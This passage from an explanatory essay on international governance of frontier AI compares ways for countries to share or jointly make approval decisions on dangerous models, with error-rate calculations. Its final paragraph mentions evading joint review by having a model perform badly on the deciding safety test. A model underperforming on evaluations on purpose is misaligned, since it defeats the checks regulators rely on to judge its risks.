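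The guidance concerns how to test a model, but even a perfect test doesn't settle what a government should do about the result. Suppose two countries run the same test and find that 15 percent of biology students can complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with a model's help, compared with 10 percent without it. Both countries interpret the result correctly, but one refuses the model because it considers the increase too dangerous. The other approves it because it trusts the developer's filter to block such requests and its hospitals want to use the model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain and the EU could recognise each other's test results and still set their own limits on acceptable risk.

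The two bodies also have different powers, so even if they agreed that a model was dangerous, only the EU's AI Office could act against the developer.

China has shown some interest in recognition too. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a forum based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study by Chinese and foreign experts. It warns that different risk categories and tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, and only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

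Regulators that follow the same guidance will probably miss the same dangers. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that institutions sometimes interpret the same results separately when the methods are uncertain. An agreement should probably also fund some independent testing, although companies will complain about the duplication.

### Four ways to repair a first-decision rule

If governments want one country's decision to bind the others, they could limit shopping for lenient regulators in at least four ways. They could set a minimum standard for regulators, assign cases by lottery, let other countries object before an approval takes effect, or decide jointly. The table applies each option to the three-regulator example, in which the lenient regulator approves 40 percent of unsafe models, the moderate one 20 percent and the strict one 10 percent.

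| Rule | Unsafe models released, independent errors | Unsafe models released, strictness only |
|---|---|---|
| First decision binds, developer chooses | 40% | 40% |
| Minimum standard: no regulator may wrongly approve more than 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Lottery assigns the regulator | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Objections stop half the wrongful approvals | 20% | 20% |
| All three review, majority decides | 12.4% | 20% |

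### A common minimum standard

As Malta's crypto licence showed, a minimum standard would work only if it applied to what regulators do as well as what their laws require. The Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, assesses both whether countries have the right rules and whether those rules work in practice. Inspectors could repeat a sample of each AI regulator's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

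Governments would have to let outsiders judge their regulators, and might need years to agree on the standard for judging them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that places such as the EU, South Korea and Singapore regulate much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces, so a model could need approval in one country and fall outside the rules in another.

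A numerical threshold is clearer but soon goes out of date. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which it released that year. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting, but each adjustment would require another agreement.

Strict countries have the most to lose from a shared standard. The standard that every country can accept may be low, and under a first-decision rule a strict country could not demand more of a model that another country had approved. The international system for certifying electrical equipment forbids countries from repeating each other's tests, partly to stop them from making approval more political. That is reasonable for products such as kettles, because engineers largely agree on how to test them.

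### Assignment the developer cannot influence

A lottery works only if the draw is final. If a developer that drew the strict or moderate regulator could withdraw and draw a second time, the share of unsafe models released would rise from 23.3 to 28.9 percent. Combining a final draw with the minimum standard would lower the share to 16.7 percent.

A lottery need not take longer than any other single review, but secrecy would be a serious problem. An American company might have to show its most valuable technology to a government it would never have chosen, and its own government might forbid this. So few authorities can test frontier models that the lottery might only choose between the British and American governments, and the American government has already asked to go first. Rotating cases among smaller countries would require each to keep expert staff who might review only one important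 model every few years.

A lottery is also unfair to developers, because a safe model assigned to the strict regulator would be four times as likely to be shut out of every market as one assigned to the lenient regulator. Making regulators more alike first would remedy this, so a lottery probably makes sense only with a minimum standard.

### A short period for objections

A third option is to give the other countries the full file and, say, two weeks to object before an approval takes effect. An objection would suspend the approval while a joint panel examined the case. The objection period would delay every model by two weeks, including safe ones and those that people need to defend their computer systems. Sharing the file with more governments would also make it more likely that secrets leak.

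A group the size of the EU would have to decide how many objections should suspend an approval. Suppose each of 26 other countries has a 2 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, independently of the rest. If one objection is enough, 41 percent of safe models would be suspended. If two are needed, about 9 percent would be. Real objections would tend to cluster, because officials talk to each other and read the same news, but a single country should probably not be able to stop a release everywhere.

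Some people oppose any foreign veto, and their case is reasonable. Foreign officials do not answer to the voters who would lose access to the model. They could object to protect a developer of their own or to win an unrelated concession. Even a short suspension could make a company lose its lead over a rival.

Limiting each suspension to the objecting country's own territory would resolve most of this. France could keep a model off the French market, as it could without any agreement, and Americans could go on using it. The developer would lose some customers, but no other country could stop it from serving its home market.

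This does not work for published weights, whose release nobody can reverse. For those releases, governments have to choose between allowing some foreign veto and letting one country accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Most of the world is already subject to a foreign veto, as the shutdown of Fable showed.

### One joint decision for the riskiest models

The fourth repair would send the most dangerous models to several countries' assessors at once, much as the EU handles new gene therapies. In the example, when the three regulators' errors are independent, majority voting releases 12.4 percent of unsafe models and blocks 3.3 percent of safe ones, fewer than the 5 percent that the lenient regulator blocks by itself. One regulator's mistake affects the outcome only if another makes the same mistake. When the regulators differ only in strictness, the moderate one always has the deciding vote,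 so majority voting releases 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones.

These gains require three full reviews, and the decision may have to wait until two reviewers agree. Experts from several governments would also see a developer's most sensitive material. Trager and colleagues warn that less advanced countries might use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. They therefore want national regulators to deal with companies directly. A joint team could limit this exposure by working inside the developer's offices, or by splitting the tests so that each country saw only part of the material.

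Sovereignty is a harder problem, because the United States would have to accept that other countries could outvote it on an American model, and China the same for a Chinese one. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI body could do likewise, but a reserved seat would not let either country block a decision. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections only 13 years after it was founded. If either country stayed out, the joint decision would not cover its models, and users elsewhere could still download any model whose weights its developers published.

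Members would also have to define which models are risky enough for joint review. A developer could try to keep its model just below the threshold, for example by splitting a dangerous ability between two products or letting the model do badly on the deciding test. Assessors could make this less of a problem by sending any model that worried them for joint review, whatever its score, but developers would then not know in advance which procedure would apply.
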